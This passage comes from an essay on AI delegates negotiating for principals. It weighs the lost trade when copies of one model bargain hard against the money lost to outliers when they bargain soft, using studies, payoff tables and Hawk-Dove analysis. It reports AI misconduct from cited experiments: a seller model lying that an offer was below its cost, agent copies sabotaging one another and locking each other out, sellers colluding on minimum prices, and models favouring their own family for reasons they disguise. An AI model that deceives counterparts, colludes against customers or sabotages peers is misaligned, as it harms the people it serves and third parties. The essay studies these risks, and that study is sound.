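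Ballestero and colleagues point out that two players with identical instructions can differ reliably only if they are unlike each other or can choose at random. They tested randomness by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the lowest setting, copies matched more often in all three conditions. At the highest, they matched somewhat less often, but the change was not statistically significant, and people were still better at differing.

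Explicitly asking for randomness worked better. When models were told to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time, so the models could evidently vary their answers more than they usually did. Giving them the ages, occupations and other traits of the human participants also brought their answers closer to people's, but copies still matched far more often than people did when differing was rewarded. Differences between principals might therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

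The researchers also told some models that the other player was an identical copy, and others that it was a person. Neither statement had a significant effect on average. Models that don't reason before answering got noticeably better at differing from the other player when they were told they faced a copy, but they had been worse at it to begin with.

These were games without communication, not negotiations, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Making different choices is harder in bargaining because a delegate has only two options, to yield or to hold. Two random picks from hundreds of cities will rarely match, but two delegates that each tossed a fair coin would make the same choice half the time.

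Bargaining is easier in another respect, because it often has a solution that doesn't require the players to act differently. In the demand game, both players can ask for 50%. Copies are good at converging on an obvious answer, and an even split is one of the most obvious. The two hard delegates can't calculate an even split because they don't know each other's reservation values, but if they open at 92 and 68 and both propose meeting halfway, they still arrive at 80.

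Some things can't be split, such as an exclusive contract or the only delivery slot before a holiday, so somebody has to go without. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents submitted jobs to a system that could process only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, each agent began repeating its requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

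### Giving way because of one's role

Copies of a model usually negotiate in different roles, one as buyer and the other as seller, so a model that bargains hard in one role and soft in the other will not reach an impasse with itself. Qwen3-Max, whose copies gave the buyer 91% of the surplus in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, is close to this. Its lean toward buyers is bad for sellers, but it acts as a rule for which side yields.

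The order of moves can have the same effect. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models bargain with copies of themselves over the price of one item, using two, four or six messages. The final message could only accept or reject, so with two messages the first speaker made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. When both sides knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value, sellers running GPT-5.1 got 97.3% of the surplus in the deals they made as first speaker and 0.4% in those they made as second speaker. For the item that cost the seller 60 and was worth 100 to the buyer, those shares correspond to prices of about 99 and 60.

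The same model was extremely demanding when it made an offer and extremely accommodating when it received one. Longer conversations reduced the advantage of speaking first for GPT-5.1, whose sellers got 74.5% when they spoke first and 32.6% when they spoke second in six-message conversations. They barely reduced it for Grok 4.7, whose sellers still got 98.7% and 17.4%, respectively. A principal's result with such a delegate would depend heavily on who opened the negotiation, which may just be whoever sent the first email.

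GPT-5.1 also became more demanding as time ran out. In negotiations with six messages, the fifth is the last chance to make an offer. When both sides had full information, 17 of 30 negotiations between copies reached the fifth message, and in 13 of those 17 the final offer asked for more than that delegate's previous one. When the delegates knew only that a profitable price existed, 5 of 30 reached the fifth message, and 2 of those 5 final offers asked for more. A last offer is a commitment of the kind Schelling described, because the other side cannot counter it.

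Roles can also make one side yield repeatedly. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models made all the bids. The sellers' share of the surplus kept growing because the buyers accepted smaller and smaller gains rather than get nothing from a failed trade. When the bidders instead followed a simple learning rule, which mostly repeats what has worked and occasionally tries something else, the buyers' surplus stayed roughly constant. Each concession by the language-model buyers was sensible on its own, but they avoided impasse at their principals' expense.

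### What talking can fix

By talking first, delegates can discover a clash before they lose anything. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested this in a game that resembles the demand game with a discussion beforehand. Two agents share a limited stock of resources, such as wood and stone, which each needs for private projects. They exchange up to five messages each and then simultaneously decide how much to take. If their combined claims on any resource exceed the supply, both get nothing for that round.

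In the most competitive version, the best joint result was half the total the two agents could have earned if each had had the stock to itself. Copies that could not talk to each other overclaimed in 78% of rounds and achieved 18.0% of the best joint result. When they could talk, they overclaimed in about 30% of rounds and achieved 63.2%.

Yao and colleagues also paired different models, which makes this one of the few experiments to show whether sharing a model causes clashes.

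| Agents in the most competitive version | Rounds in which they overclaimed |
|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5 mini | 22.7% |
| Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% |
| Two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash | 38.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% |

Every mixed pair overclaimed less often than either of its models did when paired with a copy of itself. The gap for Qwen and Sonnet is too small to mean much, but the other two are substantial. Ability can't explain those gaps, because pairing a stronger model with a weaker one should produce a result in between. Most likely, copies tend to claim the same thing at the same time, even after discussing it. The experiment used only three models, none of which is now a leading model.

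Most of the clashes were temporary. The agents played four rounds, and after a round in which they overclaimed, the next round produced a positive score 83.3% of the time. A firm that negotiates with the same supplier every month could recover from a failure similarly, but someone selling a house may get only one chance with a given buyer.

Memory did not always help. Pairs of Qwen agents that remembered previous rounds repeated the same inferior allocation in 31 of 51 cases where their goals were fully compatible and a better plan was available. When one agent's memory was wiped between rounds, pairs did so in 5 of 24 cases. The agents tended to stay with an early proposal once it had worked tolerably well.

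Copies that can talk to each other don't always use the chance well, either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, or betraying the other, but both lose if both defect, Anthropic found that copies that could communicate still settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Anthropic gives no figures for how often this happened.

Talk also lets delegates bluff. In one negotiation run by Erdogan and colleagues, a GPT-5.1 buyer valued an item at 26.60, and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.40. The buyer offered 23.30, then 25, then 26. The seller said 25 was below its cost, although it had correctly calculated in its private reasoning that this price would bring a profit of 2.60. It then rejected 26 with the same false claim, and both principals got nothing. The two delegates ran different models, so a shared lean did not cause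 the impasse. But if a model used by many sellers had a habit of bluffing about costs, the same failure could occur in many small deals at once.

### Recognising a copy

If two delegates knew they were copies, each might reason that the other would make the same demand. Demanding 80% would then lead to an impasse, and the best demand would be 50%. This reasoning is contentious because changing one delegate's demand does not cause the other's to change. Similarity-based cooperation reaches the same result less controversially, by starting from the rule a principal would choose for a delegate in advance.

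Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues developed the idea in *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023). Before playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player sees a single number that measures how different the two players' decision rules are. A player can then follow the rule "cooperate if we are similar enough, otherwise defect". Anyone who changes this rule to exploit copies becomes less similar to them and loses their cooperation. The researchers proved that this number allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting the players read each other's entire code.

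In bargaining, the rule could be to demand 50% of the surplus from a copy and 80% from anyone else. Two copies would gain 20 each. If one principal secretly changed their delegate to demand 80% from copies too, both delegates would detect the difference from the measure of similarity and demand 80%, and that principal would gain nothing. The rule therefore deters such changes, but only if the measure is accurate and hard to fake.

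Current models treat some counterparts differently depending on what they are told about them. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) placed five models in seven workplace situations, such as sharing computing time with another agent or managing an agent that received abusive comments. They measured how often each model helped or comforted the other agent. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for models of their own family, while Grok 4.3 did less for other Groks. Cassel et al. also cite a finding by Kundu et al. that models cooperate more with models they are told are very similar to themselves.

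Claude responded to the other agent's label. In a test where another agent wanted some of its resources, Claude gave them up 51% of the time when the agent was GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, but 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. An outlier could therefore get better treatment by using the right name. This would be disastrous for a rule like the one above, since a hard delegate posing as a copy would collect its 80% whenever the other side was willing to go that low.

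The favouritism would also be hard for a principal to spot. Claude usually cited efficiency when it gave resources to another Claude, and the need to concentrate on its own task when it refused a different model. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose delegate offers less credit to customers represented by GPT than to those represented by Claude. The customers using GPT would get worse loans because of their choice of software. The lender might also suffer if its delegate was too generous to the customers it favoured.

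None of these situations involved haggling over a price, and the bargaining evidence doesn't clearly show that models from the same family reach agreement more often. When Oh and colleagues had several models buy a single product from a seller running Gemini-1.5-Pro, a buyer running the same model made a deal 76.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 86.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemini-1.5-Flash, from the seller's own family, had the lowest of these rates at 63.2%. All of these models are old, but if sharing a family made agreement much easier, the effect should have been visible here.

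Easier agreement between copies would not necessarily be good for their principals. Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible orders on a shared computer system. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, they sabotaged one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement, while 98% of runs with the more recent Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some truces, the agents stood down and nobody got a finished program. Standing down and asking a person to decide was probably right there, but in a negotiation, a delegate that dropped its principal's claim to keep the peace with a copy would be disloyal.

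Copies may also agree on terms that harm people outside the negotiation. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round if they had a private channel. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. The sellers profited, and their customers would have paid higher prices.

### How often delegates fail to agree

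In most tests, delegates usually reach a deal. Copies agreed 98.9% of the time in Liang and Xu's negotiations, and fairly recent models reached a deal 96.4% of the time under the standard prompt in the study by Oh and colleagues. The deadlocks in Zhu and colleagues' study often involved buyers who could not afford any sensible price. These results suggest that few current models have a strong hard lean in ordinary haggling. A model that almost always agrees with its copies can't have much of a hard lean, so the results don't show that such a lean would do little harm.

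Agreement is less reliable when delegates can exchange only a few messages. Erdogan and colleagues used only pairs of values that allowed a profitable deal, and in one condition they told both delegates that such a deal existed. Copies of GPT-5.1 limited to four messages still failed to agree 30% of the time, and copies of Grok 4.7 limited to six messages failed 20% of the time. When the delegates learned each other's exact values, the failure rates fell to 6.7% and zero.

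With that improvement, the splits became much less even. The researchers scored deals on a scale where an even split gets 1 and a 95–5 split gets about 0.19. Among deals between copies, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.89 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7. With more information, these delegates stopped walking away, but the first speaker could also see how little the other side might accept.

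The strongest evidence of impasse among current models comes from another experiment in the same study. In each double auction, three buyers and three sellers, all running the same model, each submitted one price simultaneously, without talking to one another. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In the limited-information condition, agents knew their own value or cost and how everyone ranked. In the full-information condition, they knew everyone's exact figures.

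| Model | Share of possible gains achieved with limited information | With full information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with full information. The auctions nearly always paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and trades between every profitable pair would have achieved over 99% of the possible gains. But with full information, sellers asked for more above their costs with every model, and buyers bid further below their values with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. As in the demand game, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay 100 is tempted to ask for 92, and a buyer who knows that the seller would take 60 is tempted to bid 68, and if both do so, they don't trade.

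Full information reduced trade most where the deals were most valuable. Erdogan and colleagues sorted their markets by how much the last profitable pair stood to gain. When that gain was 2 to 8, full information led several models to complete more trades. When it was 35 to 50, a range that includes the 40 in the running example, nine of the ten models completed fewer. A large surplus gives both sides more room to demand too much, and more value is lost when the deal fails.

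These failures also occurred between different models, so sharing a model was not their main cause. The researchers repeated the auctions with one model buying and another selling, using all six pairings of four models. Full information lowered the gains in every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Gains fell even in the pairings with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had benefited from full information when it traded with its own copies. Yao and colleagues found the reverse in their resource game, where mixed pairs clashed less. The auctions suggest that models from several companies respond to full information by bargaining hard. If so, a principal who switched supplier would probably still encounter this response.

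The experiment is limited because the researchers set the models to a low level of reasoning, ran each of the 30 markets once per condition, and tested no human traders. A private negotiation also differs from a sealed auction, because delegates whose offers of 92 and 68 don't match can usually make another offer. The result applies most directly to markets in which software submits final prices all at once. In those markets, publishing more information about buyers and sellers could make many delegates raise their demands on the same day.

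## Which error is worse as one model's market share grows

If thousands of delegates lean toward hard bargaining, much of a market's trade can stop. If they lean toward soft bargaining, trade continues, but outliers take money from them. Putting both errors in the same market and counting both the lost trade and the lost money helps to compare them.

### One market with both errors

The figures here are invented for illustration. Each pair of buyer and seller has a surplus of 100 to divide. Two soft delegates split it evenly, a hard delegate facing a soft one gets 80, and two hard delegates make no deal.

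| | Other side soft | Other side hard |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delegate gets | 50 | 20 |
| Hard delegate gets | 80 | 0 |

Let p be the share of delegates that are hard, and suppose that delegates meet at random. Two hard delegates meet in p² of negotiations, and each of these meetings wastes the whole 100. A hard delegate meets a soft one in 2p(1 − p) of negotiations, and the soft side then gets 30 less than an even split. The averages per negotiation are:

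lost surplus = 100 × p²

transfer = 60 × p × (1 − p)

A transfer makes one principal richer and another poorer by the same amount, while nobody receives the lost surplus.

| Share of hard delegates | Lost surplus | Transfer from soft to hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 90% | 81 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

If 90% of delegates run a soft model and the rest run hard ones, the lost surplus is 1, compared with 81 if 90% run a hard model and the rest run soft ones. The transfer is 5.4 either way, but it comes from users of the dominant model when that model is soft and from users of other models when it is hard.

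The same calculation works for any market share m, as long as the remaining delegates have the opposite lean. Making the dominant model hard instead of soft adds 100 × (2m − 1) to the lost surplus and leaves the transfer unchanged. The difference is zero at half the market, 40 at a 70% share and 80 at a 90% share. On these assumptions, hardness is the worse error for any model with more than half the market, and the difference grows linearly with the model's share.

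### Why hardness spreads, and where it stops

Principals choosing for themselves would still move towards hardness. When 10% of delegates are hard, a hard delegate averages 72 and a soft one averages 47. As more principals switch, hard delegates meet each other more often and their advantage shrinks:

average for a hard delegate = 80 × (1 − p)

average for a soft delegate = 50 − 30 × p

The averages are equal when p is 60%, the same balance point as in the demand game. Above 60%, a principal does better with a soft delegate, because 20 from a hard counterpart is better than nothing. Individual choices therefore push the market towards 60% from either direction. At 60%, the market wastes 36% of its surplus, and everyone averages 32 instead of the 50 they would get if all delegates were soft.

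This is the Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of work that John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species often settle contests without serious injury. Hawks fight for a resource worth V, while doves share it with each other and retreat from hawks. When two hawks meet, one wins V and the other suffers an injury costing C. If C is larger than V, the population settles at a hawk share of V ÷ C. Subtracting 20 from every payoff in the bargaining example gives this game with V = 60 and C = 100. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1973 work as an example of frequency-dependent selection, in which a behaviour's success depends on how common it is. It suggests applying the idea to AI agents.

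If hard delegates insist on a fraction h of the surplus, individual choices lead the share of hard delegates to settle at 2h − 1. With a demand of 60%, only 20% of delegates end up hard and the market wastes 4% of its surplus. With a demand of 90%, 80% end up hard and the market wastes 64%. Individual choice therefore limits the damage from mild hardness quite well, but if every delegate demanded 60%, no two of them could agree.

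The result also changes if buyers and sellers adapt separately. Suppose 50% of buyers' delegates and 70% of sellers' delegates are hard. Buyers meet so many hard sellers that they earn more by yielding, while sellers meet enough soft buyers to earn more by holding out. Each side's adjustment strengthens the other's, until every seller is hard and every buyer is soft. No value is then wasted, but buyers give up 30 in every deal.

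Real delegates may drift more slowly, or in a different direction. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated cooperation game. The game ran over several generations, and later agents could inherit strategies that had worked. Populations of Claude kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were frequently below 60%. The models are old and the game was not bargaining, but the result is some evidence that the same incentives can change different models' behavior in different ways.

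### When a vendor changes every copy

A vendor's update can move the market past the 60% point in one step. Suppose again that a soft model runs 90% of the delegates and the rest are hard. The vendor tries a harder version on 1% of its users. Those users average about 71 per negotiation and its other users average 47, so the vendor judges the trial a great success and releases the new version to all its users. Every delegate in the market is now hard, and no negotiation ends in a deal.

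The trial measured how well a hard delegate does while most other delegates are still soft. Even a gradual release could mislead the vendor, because users with the update would do better than users without it until about 56% of its users had it. The average for all its users would fall from the start, because they would increasingly bargain against each other. The vendor would need to track that average as well as the difference between the two groups.

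After the full release, a principal who returned to a soft delegate would get 20 instead of nothing. Principals therefore have a strong incentive to reverse the change, but they can do so only if they have another model or can write instructions that soften this one. Otherwise they have to wait for the vendor to do it.

Training can shift a model toward winning more surplus or toward closing more deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 to haggle. They first had the models imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. They then trained the models against one fixed opponent using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns. The deal rate recovered, but the models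 lost some of the surplus they had gained.

Bergemann and colleagues explain that the imitation stage taught the models to hold out for good terms, and the reinforcement stage taught them to close deals. The rewards did not distinguish between walking away sensibly and accepting a bad deal. If a vendor had released the model after the imitation stage, all its users would have received a tougher delegate at once. Training against a single fixed opponent would also not have shown how two copies of the new version bargained with each other.

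Even a perfect 60–40 mix of hard and soft copies would waste 36% of the surplus, and copies are unlikely to achieve that mix. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded copies for giving different answers in a naming task, the copies often matched anyway. Pairs of models that gave similar answers without any reward also tended to match when rewarded for differing, so a vendor could get some warning of this problem from how alike its copies are in ordinary use. The researchers didn't test whether the same holds for bargaining.

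### What could make softness worse

The transfer in the example depends on how often hard outliers face soft delegates. When 10% of delegates are hard, random matching pairs them with soft delegates in 18% of negotiations, but one automated seller can bargain with thousands of buyers at once. If hard outliers faced soft delegates in 90% of negotiations, the transfer would rise from 5.4 to 27. It could never exceed 30, the most a soft delegate loses compared with an even split, so more frequent pairings alone couldn't bring it close to a loss of 81.

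The transfer can reach 81 if delegates accept deals worse than their reservation value. An impasse costs at most the surplus, but a naive delegate can lose as much as its principal has authorised it to spend. If outliers are in 18% of negotiations, the average victim would have to end up 400 worse off than with no deal, compared with only 40 if outliers are in 90%. A delegate that has a large budget and tends to trust its counterpart could easily lose 40.

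Some exploitation also destroys value. If an item costs its seller 60 but is worth only 50 to the buyer, a sale at 70 gives the seller 10 and costs the buyer 20, so together they are 10 worse off. Outliers also spend money finding tactics that work. At the market share where an attack just becomes profitable, the search costs as much as the outlier takes, so the whole transfer is wasted.

Bergemann and colleagues found that models rarely accepted a loss, meaning a deal beyond their reservation value, in ordinary haggling. They tested five models on 600 products, including 200 for which no price suited both sides. On those 200, buyers accepted a loss at most 0.4% of the time, and sellers did so between 0% (o3) and 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of the time. When some price did suit both sides, every model accepted a loss less than 1% of the time. But the instructions made the delegates calculate their gain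 before each decision, and their counterparts were ordinary models that had not searched for a weakness. An outlier that did search for one would probably get more of these deals.

### When hard delegates do reach agreement

The payoff table assumes that two hard delegates never agree. In practice they may usually settle after a struggle. Suppose they fail at a rate f and otherwise split the surplus evenly. Users of a hard model then lose something when they meet each other, but they still gain 30 whenever they meet a soft delegate. If the hard model has a market share m, its users break even with an even split when:

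f = 0.6 × (1 − m) ÷ m

| Hard model's market share | Failure rate at which its users stop gaining |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 90% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

This is where market share matters most for a hard lean. When the model has half the market, its users can fail in most of their meetings with each other and still stay ahead, but at 99% they stay ahead only if they almost never fail. With a failure rate of 1.1%, as in Liang and Xu's self-play, they would stay ahead until the model had about 98% of the market. With the 30% rate that copies of GPT-5.1 had when limited to four messages, they would stay ahead only until it had about 67%.

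The break-even rate is also the failure rate at which the two errors do equal harm. At a 90% share, a failure rate of 6.7% makes the lost surplus 5.4, the same amount that outliers would take if the dominant model were soft. Below that rate, the impasses do less harm than the exploitation.

Tough bargaining need not reduce the number of deals. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds, pairing each of five models with every model, including itself. This appears to be the analysis that Yale publicised in December 2026. The most successful model won the largest share of the surplus and had the highest deal rate. It opened with demands far above its cost, then conceded enough to reach a deal. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and made the fewest deals.

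The winning model would make concessions, so it does not count as hard in the payoff table. An aggressive first offer does little harm if concessions follow. A vendor could therefore have its model make more aggressive first offers without necessarily causing impasses.

This result has limitations. All the models had instructions to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so their willingness to concede came partly from the prompt. A high overall deal rate against five models can also hide a lower rate against copies of the same model. The models (GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) all date from 2025, so the result is not evidence about the models people now use as delegates.

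### How long each error lasts

Suppose the negotiations in the example take place every week. A hard model with 90% of the market wastes 81 per negotiation until its vendor fixes it, while outliers take 5.4 per negotiation from a soft model with the same share. The soft error therefore has to last 15 weeks to match one week of the hard error, since 15 × 5.4 is 81. If outliers are in 90% of negotiations, they take 27 per negotiation, and the soft error matches that week's waste in three weeks.

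This counts a dollar moved from one principal to another as a dollar lost, which is a value judgement. Someone who cares only about the total surplus would give the transfer no weight, so exploitation would never catch up. If a dollar moved counts as half a dollar lost, exploitation catches up after 30 weeks, and if it counts as ten cents, after 150 weeks. A dollar moved could also count as more than a dollar lost, for instance if the outliers are rich and the people they exploit are poor.

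The soft error will probably last longer. An exploited principal still gets a completed deal, and the people in Anthropic's market barely noticed when their deals were worse. But if a hard update cuts the success rate of negotiations from 99% to 19%, anyone running the marketplace should notice within a day.

A mild lean toward hard bargaining is much less visible. Many negotiations ought to fail, as a third of those in Bergemann and colleagues' tests did, and a principal who doesn't know the other side's reservation value can't tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one. If the lean prevents one in twenty worthwhile deals, it wastes 5 per negotiation, about as much as the outliers take in the example, and it might go unnoticed for just as long.

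The comparison also assumes that the blocked deals never happen. That is reasonable for a hotel room, which can't be sold once the night has passed, but not for a house, whose owner can try again next week. If 90% of the blocked deals went ahead after the vendor fixed the model, the permanent loss would be about 8, plus any loss from the delay. Ten or eleven days of exploitation would then do as much harm as a week of impasse.

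### What a market can correct

Markets can also respond to a shared error before any vendor does. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested how far this happens in a simulated freight market. Every day for thirty days, fifty AI agents each had one load to send and ranked three of twenty trucking companies. If an agent's first choice was full, the load went to its second, then its third. Companies with more demand than they could handle raised their prices, and those with spare capacity lowered theirs. The agents did not haggle, so they shared a preference for certain companies rather than a bargaining lean.

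On the first day, the most popular company received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the simulation. When the researchers kept the companies the same and changed the agents' model, the most popular company was the same for GPT, Claude and Gemini. The agents had no shipping history to learn from, so this consensus came from the models.

How long the agents kept favouring the same companies depended mainly on the rules of the market. The three most popular companies started with 79% of first choices, but by the end of the month their share of the agents' recent choices settled at 42%. Random choice would have given them 18%. Full companies had to turn loads away, which gave their rivals work, and rising prices drove away other customers. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite kept its lead for longer but ended with a similar share.

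The agents' principals paid for this correction. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit, and the surplus of the firms sending the loads halved. Recovery from a shared error can therefore be expensive even when it begins immediately.

The choice of model still somewhat affected how much of the consensus remained. With all twenty companies on the list, the top three ended with 43% of recent choices when the agents ran on GPT, 51% with Gemini, and at most 31% with Claude. Mixing the three models had no clear effect, though five simulations were too few to rule out a modest one.

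Ezaki and colleagues also let the agents see how much capacity each company had left. This prevented most of the crowding and raised the shippers' surplus from 0.19 to 0.41. The combined surplus of shippers and trucking companies rose from 0.63 to 0.76, because more loads got a truck. Of the shippers' gain of 0.22, about 0.13 was surplus that crowding had destroyed, and about 0.09 was surplus that crowding had transferred to the trucking companies.

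Ezaki and colleagues call the first-day agreement an upper bound, because all fifty agents had the same prompt template and differed only in their stated priorities. The trucking companies followed fixed rules, but Ezaki and colleagues expect that companies able to anticipate the agents' preferences would try to attract those agents, which would probably make the concentration worse.

The study suggests that markets may correct impasse faster than exploitation. A customer turned away by a full truck goes elsewhere at once, and so can one whose negotiation fails, if a less demanding counterpart is available. If all the counterparts bargain equally hard, though, the customer will keep being refused. An exploited delegate completes its purchase and has no reason to look elsewhere, while the profits of the outlier exploiting it may attract imitators.

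### Which danger to worry about

Hammond and colleagues warn about both dangers in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, but don't rank them. They argue that a bargainer who doesn't know the other side's limits must weigh better terms against a higher risk of refusal, so even skilled agents will sometimes make incompatible demands and reach an impasse. Better AI may not solve this, because the problem lies in the incentives. They also worry that competition could favour aggressive agents, especially if developers select systems by how well they do relative to others.

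Hammond and colleagues' concern about exploitation starts from the opposite trait, a commitment to cooperating, which can make an agent a target for anyone who adapts to it. They compare this to the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer got some of the blame for its bankruptcy. They describe delegates as vulnerable extensions of their principals and expect large rewards for agents that can exploit others. A delegate trained against too narrow a range of negotiating tactics could also be disastrously overconfident when the stakes are high.

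Hadfield and Koh describe a race to the bottom as a warning about hardness. Bergemann and colleagues worry more about softness, because ordinary training rewards models for being agreeable, which prepares them poorly for bargaining.

The warning against hard bargaining is right when both sides use the same hard model, or equally hard ones, and neither side gives up its demands. The danger is greatest when missed deals can't be made later. Erdogan and colleagues' sealed auctions with full information come close to this. In such markets, a larger share for the hard model directly increases the number of failed deals.

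The warning about softness is right when copies nearly always settle with each other and outliers can reach many of them, particularly if delegates have authority to accept large losses. Copies already settle nearly always in ordinary haggling by message. A larger market share makes a soft model a more attractive target, but total harm increases only if outliers reach more deals or take more from each. If outliers stay at 1% of delegates and meet others at random, they take only about 0.6 per negotiation in the example.

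Copyright licensing could meet both sets of conditions. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that AI agents negotiate licences for creators and users, and lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the agents as new market failures. A hard model on both sides could block thousands of licences at once, but most could still go ahead a month later. If the creators' delegates were soft, a few large AI developers could bargain with nearly all of them. With the payoffs in the example, creators would then complete their licences but give up 30 of every 100 units of surplus.

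## Ways to keep one lean from deciding a whole market

A remedy for one error can make the other worse. A supplier could protect those creators by making its model bargain harder, but if the developers' delegates ran the same model, licence negotiations would start to fail. Some remedies avoid this trade-off by changing how many delegates share a lean, and others by changing the rules of the market.

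### Adding different models

Dividing a market's delegates among more models reduces both errors, because fewer delegates share any one lean. But it is hard to find models that really differ.

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested two cheap sources of variety: running the same model several times, and mixing models from different companies. They studied teams of agents that scored a piece of work from different angles, such as the security and readability of some code. After each round, the system combined the agents' output and sent the result back to all of them. Each team worked for five rounds, and the researchers measured three changes:

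- Conformity means that the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- Polarization means that their average score moves closer to either end of the scale.
- Inertia means that the average score changes less than it did in the previous round.

The teams generally showed all three. The variance of their scores typically fell to half its starting level or less, and the last change in the average was less than about a fifth of the first. A group that was learning the right answer would also converge and then stop moving, so these changes don't show a fault on their own. The evidence of harm comes from three applications.

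In the first experiment, teams of AI agents wrote code for 280 security-sensitive tasks. Teamwork reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some kinds of flaw became more common in the code that reviewers considered ready to use. Models from different companies shared many of these blind spots. In the second, teams assessed 8,000 versions of 200 résumés, which differed in the candidate's apparent gender and ethnicity. The researchers gave one agent biased instructions for two rounds, and the bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the instructions were removed. In the third, teams reviewed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, and the gap between the scores of favoured and unfavoured research areas widened with each round.

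Ten runs with different random seeds produced different scores and differently written code, but the same failures. Mixing models from different companies didn't remove the failures either.

These agents were cooperating on a joint judgement, whereas a buyer's and a seller's delegates negotiate for different prices. Delegates in separate negotiations also don't normally see each other's work, so they can't conform to it. The shared blind spots are more relevant, because an outlier can exploit a weakness that several companies' models have in common. The results also bear on using a panel of agents to check a delegate's deals. Collecting each agent's judgement before any discussion should preserve more of their differences.

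In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with only one dataset can train several classifiers that rarely all fail the same person. A classifier here gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to approve a loan. Their benchmark is a set of classifiers that are trained on separate datasets and make independent errors.

Training the classifiers on the same data may or may not come close to this, depending on what causes the errors. Training involves random choices, and if an unlucky choice caused the error, training again may correct it. If the data contain nobody like the person in question, every classifier may fail. Suppose a qualified group makes up a fraction p of the population. The probability that a sample of n people includes none of them is:

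probability of missing the group = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a small group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of 1 ÷ p people has about a 37% chance of including no one from that group. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data as the original sample, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid a similar need for extra data.

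They also prove that retraining on the same data does help if the method is replicable, meaning that it nearly always produces the same classifier from different samples when its random choices stay the same. The particular sample then matters little, so retraining with new random choices gives a nearly independent chance of success. The probability that all the classifiers fail together shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

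The proofs don't apply directly to bargaining, where there is often no single correct answer, and they don't show that language model training is replicable. The distinction between the two causes of error probably does apply. If a model concedes too readily because its training data are full of polite compromises, retraining on the same data is likely to produce another model that does the same. A vendor could instead make its delegates vary their opening offers at random. This might break up some simultaneous impasses, but it wouldn't change the average lean.

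### Limits on what a delegate can accept

A program can compare every proposed deal with the principal's reservation value and block any that is worse. This caps the loss from exploitation, which matters most when a delegate has a large budget. It doesn't prevent a deal at 68 that should have been at 80. Liu's tests showed that a program that checks only actions also won't stop a delegate from revealing its limit in a message.

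If the reservation value is correct, the check blocks no worthwhile deal. But cautious principals may add a safety margin. Suppose the surpluses in a market are evenly spread between 0 and 100, every buyer sets a limit 15 below their true reservation value, and every seller sets one 15 above. All deals with a surplus below 30 then fail. These make up 30% of the worthwhile deals but only 9% of the total surplus, because they are the least valuable. If the delegate's software suggests the same margin to everybody, the safeguard itself creates a shared hard lean.

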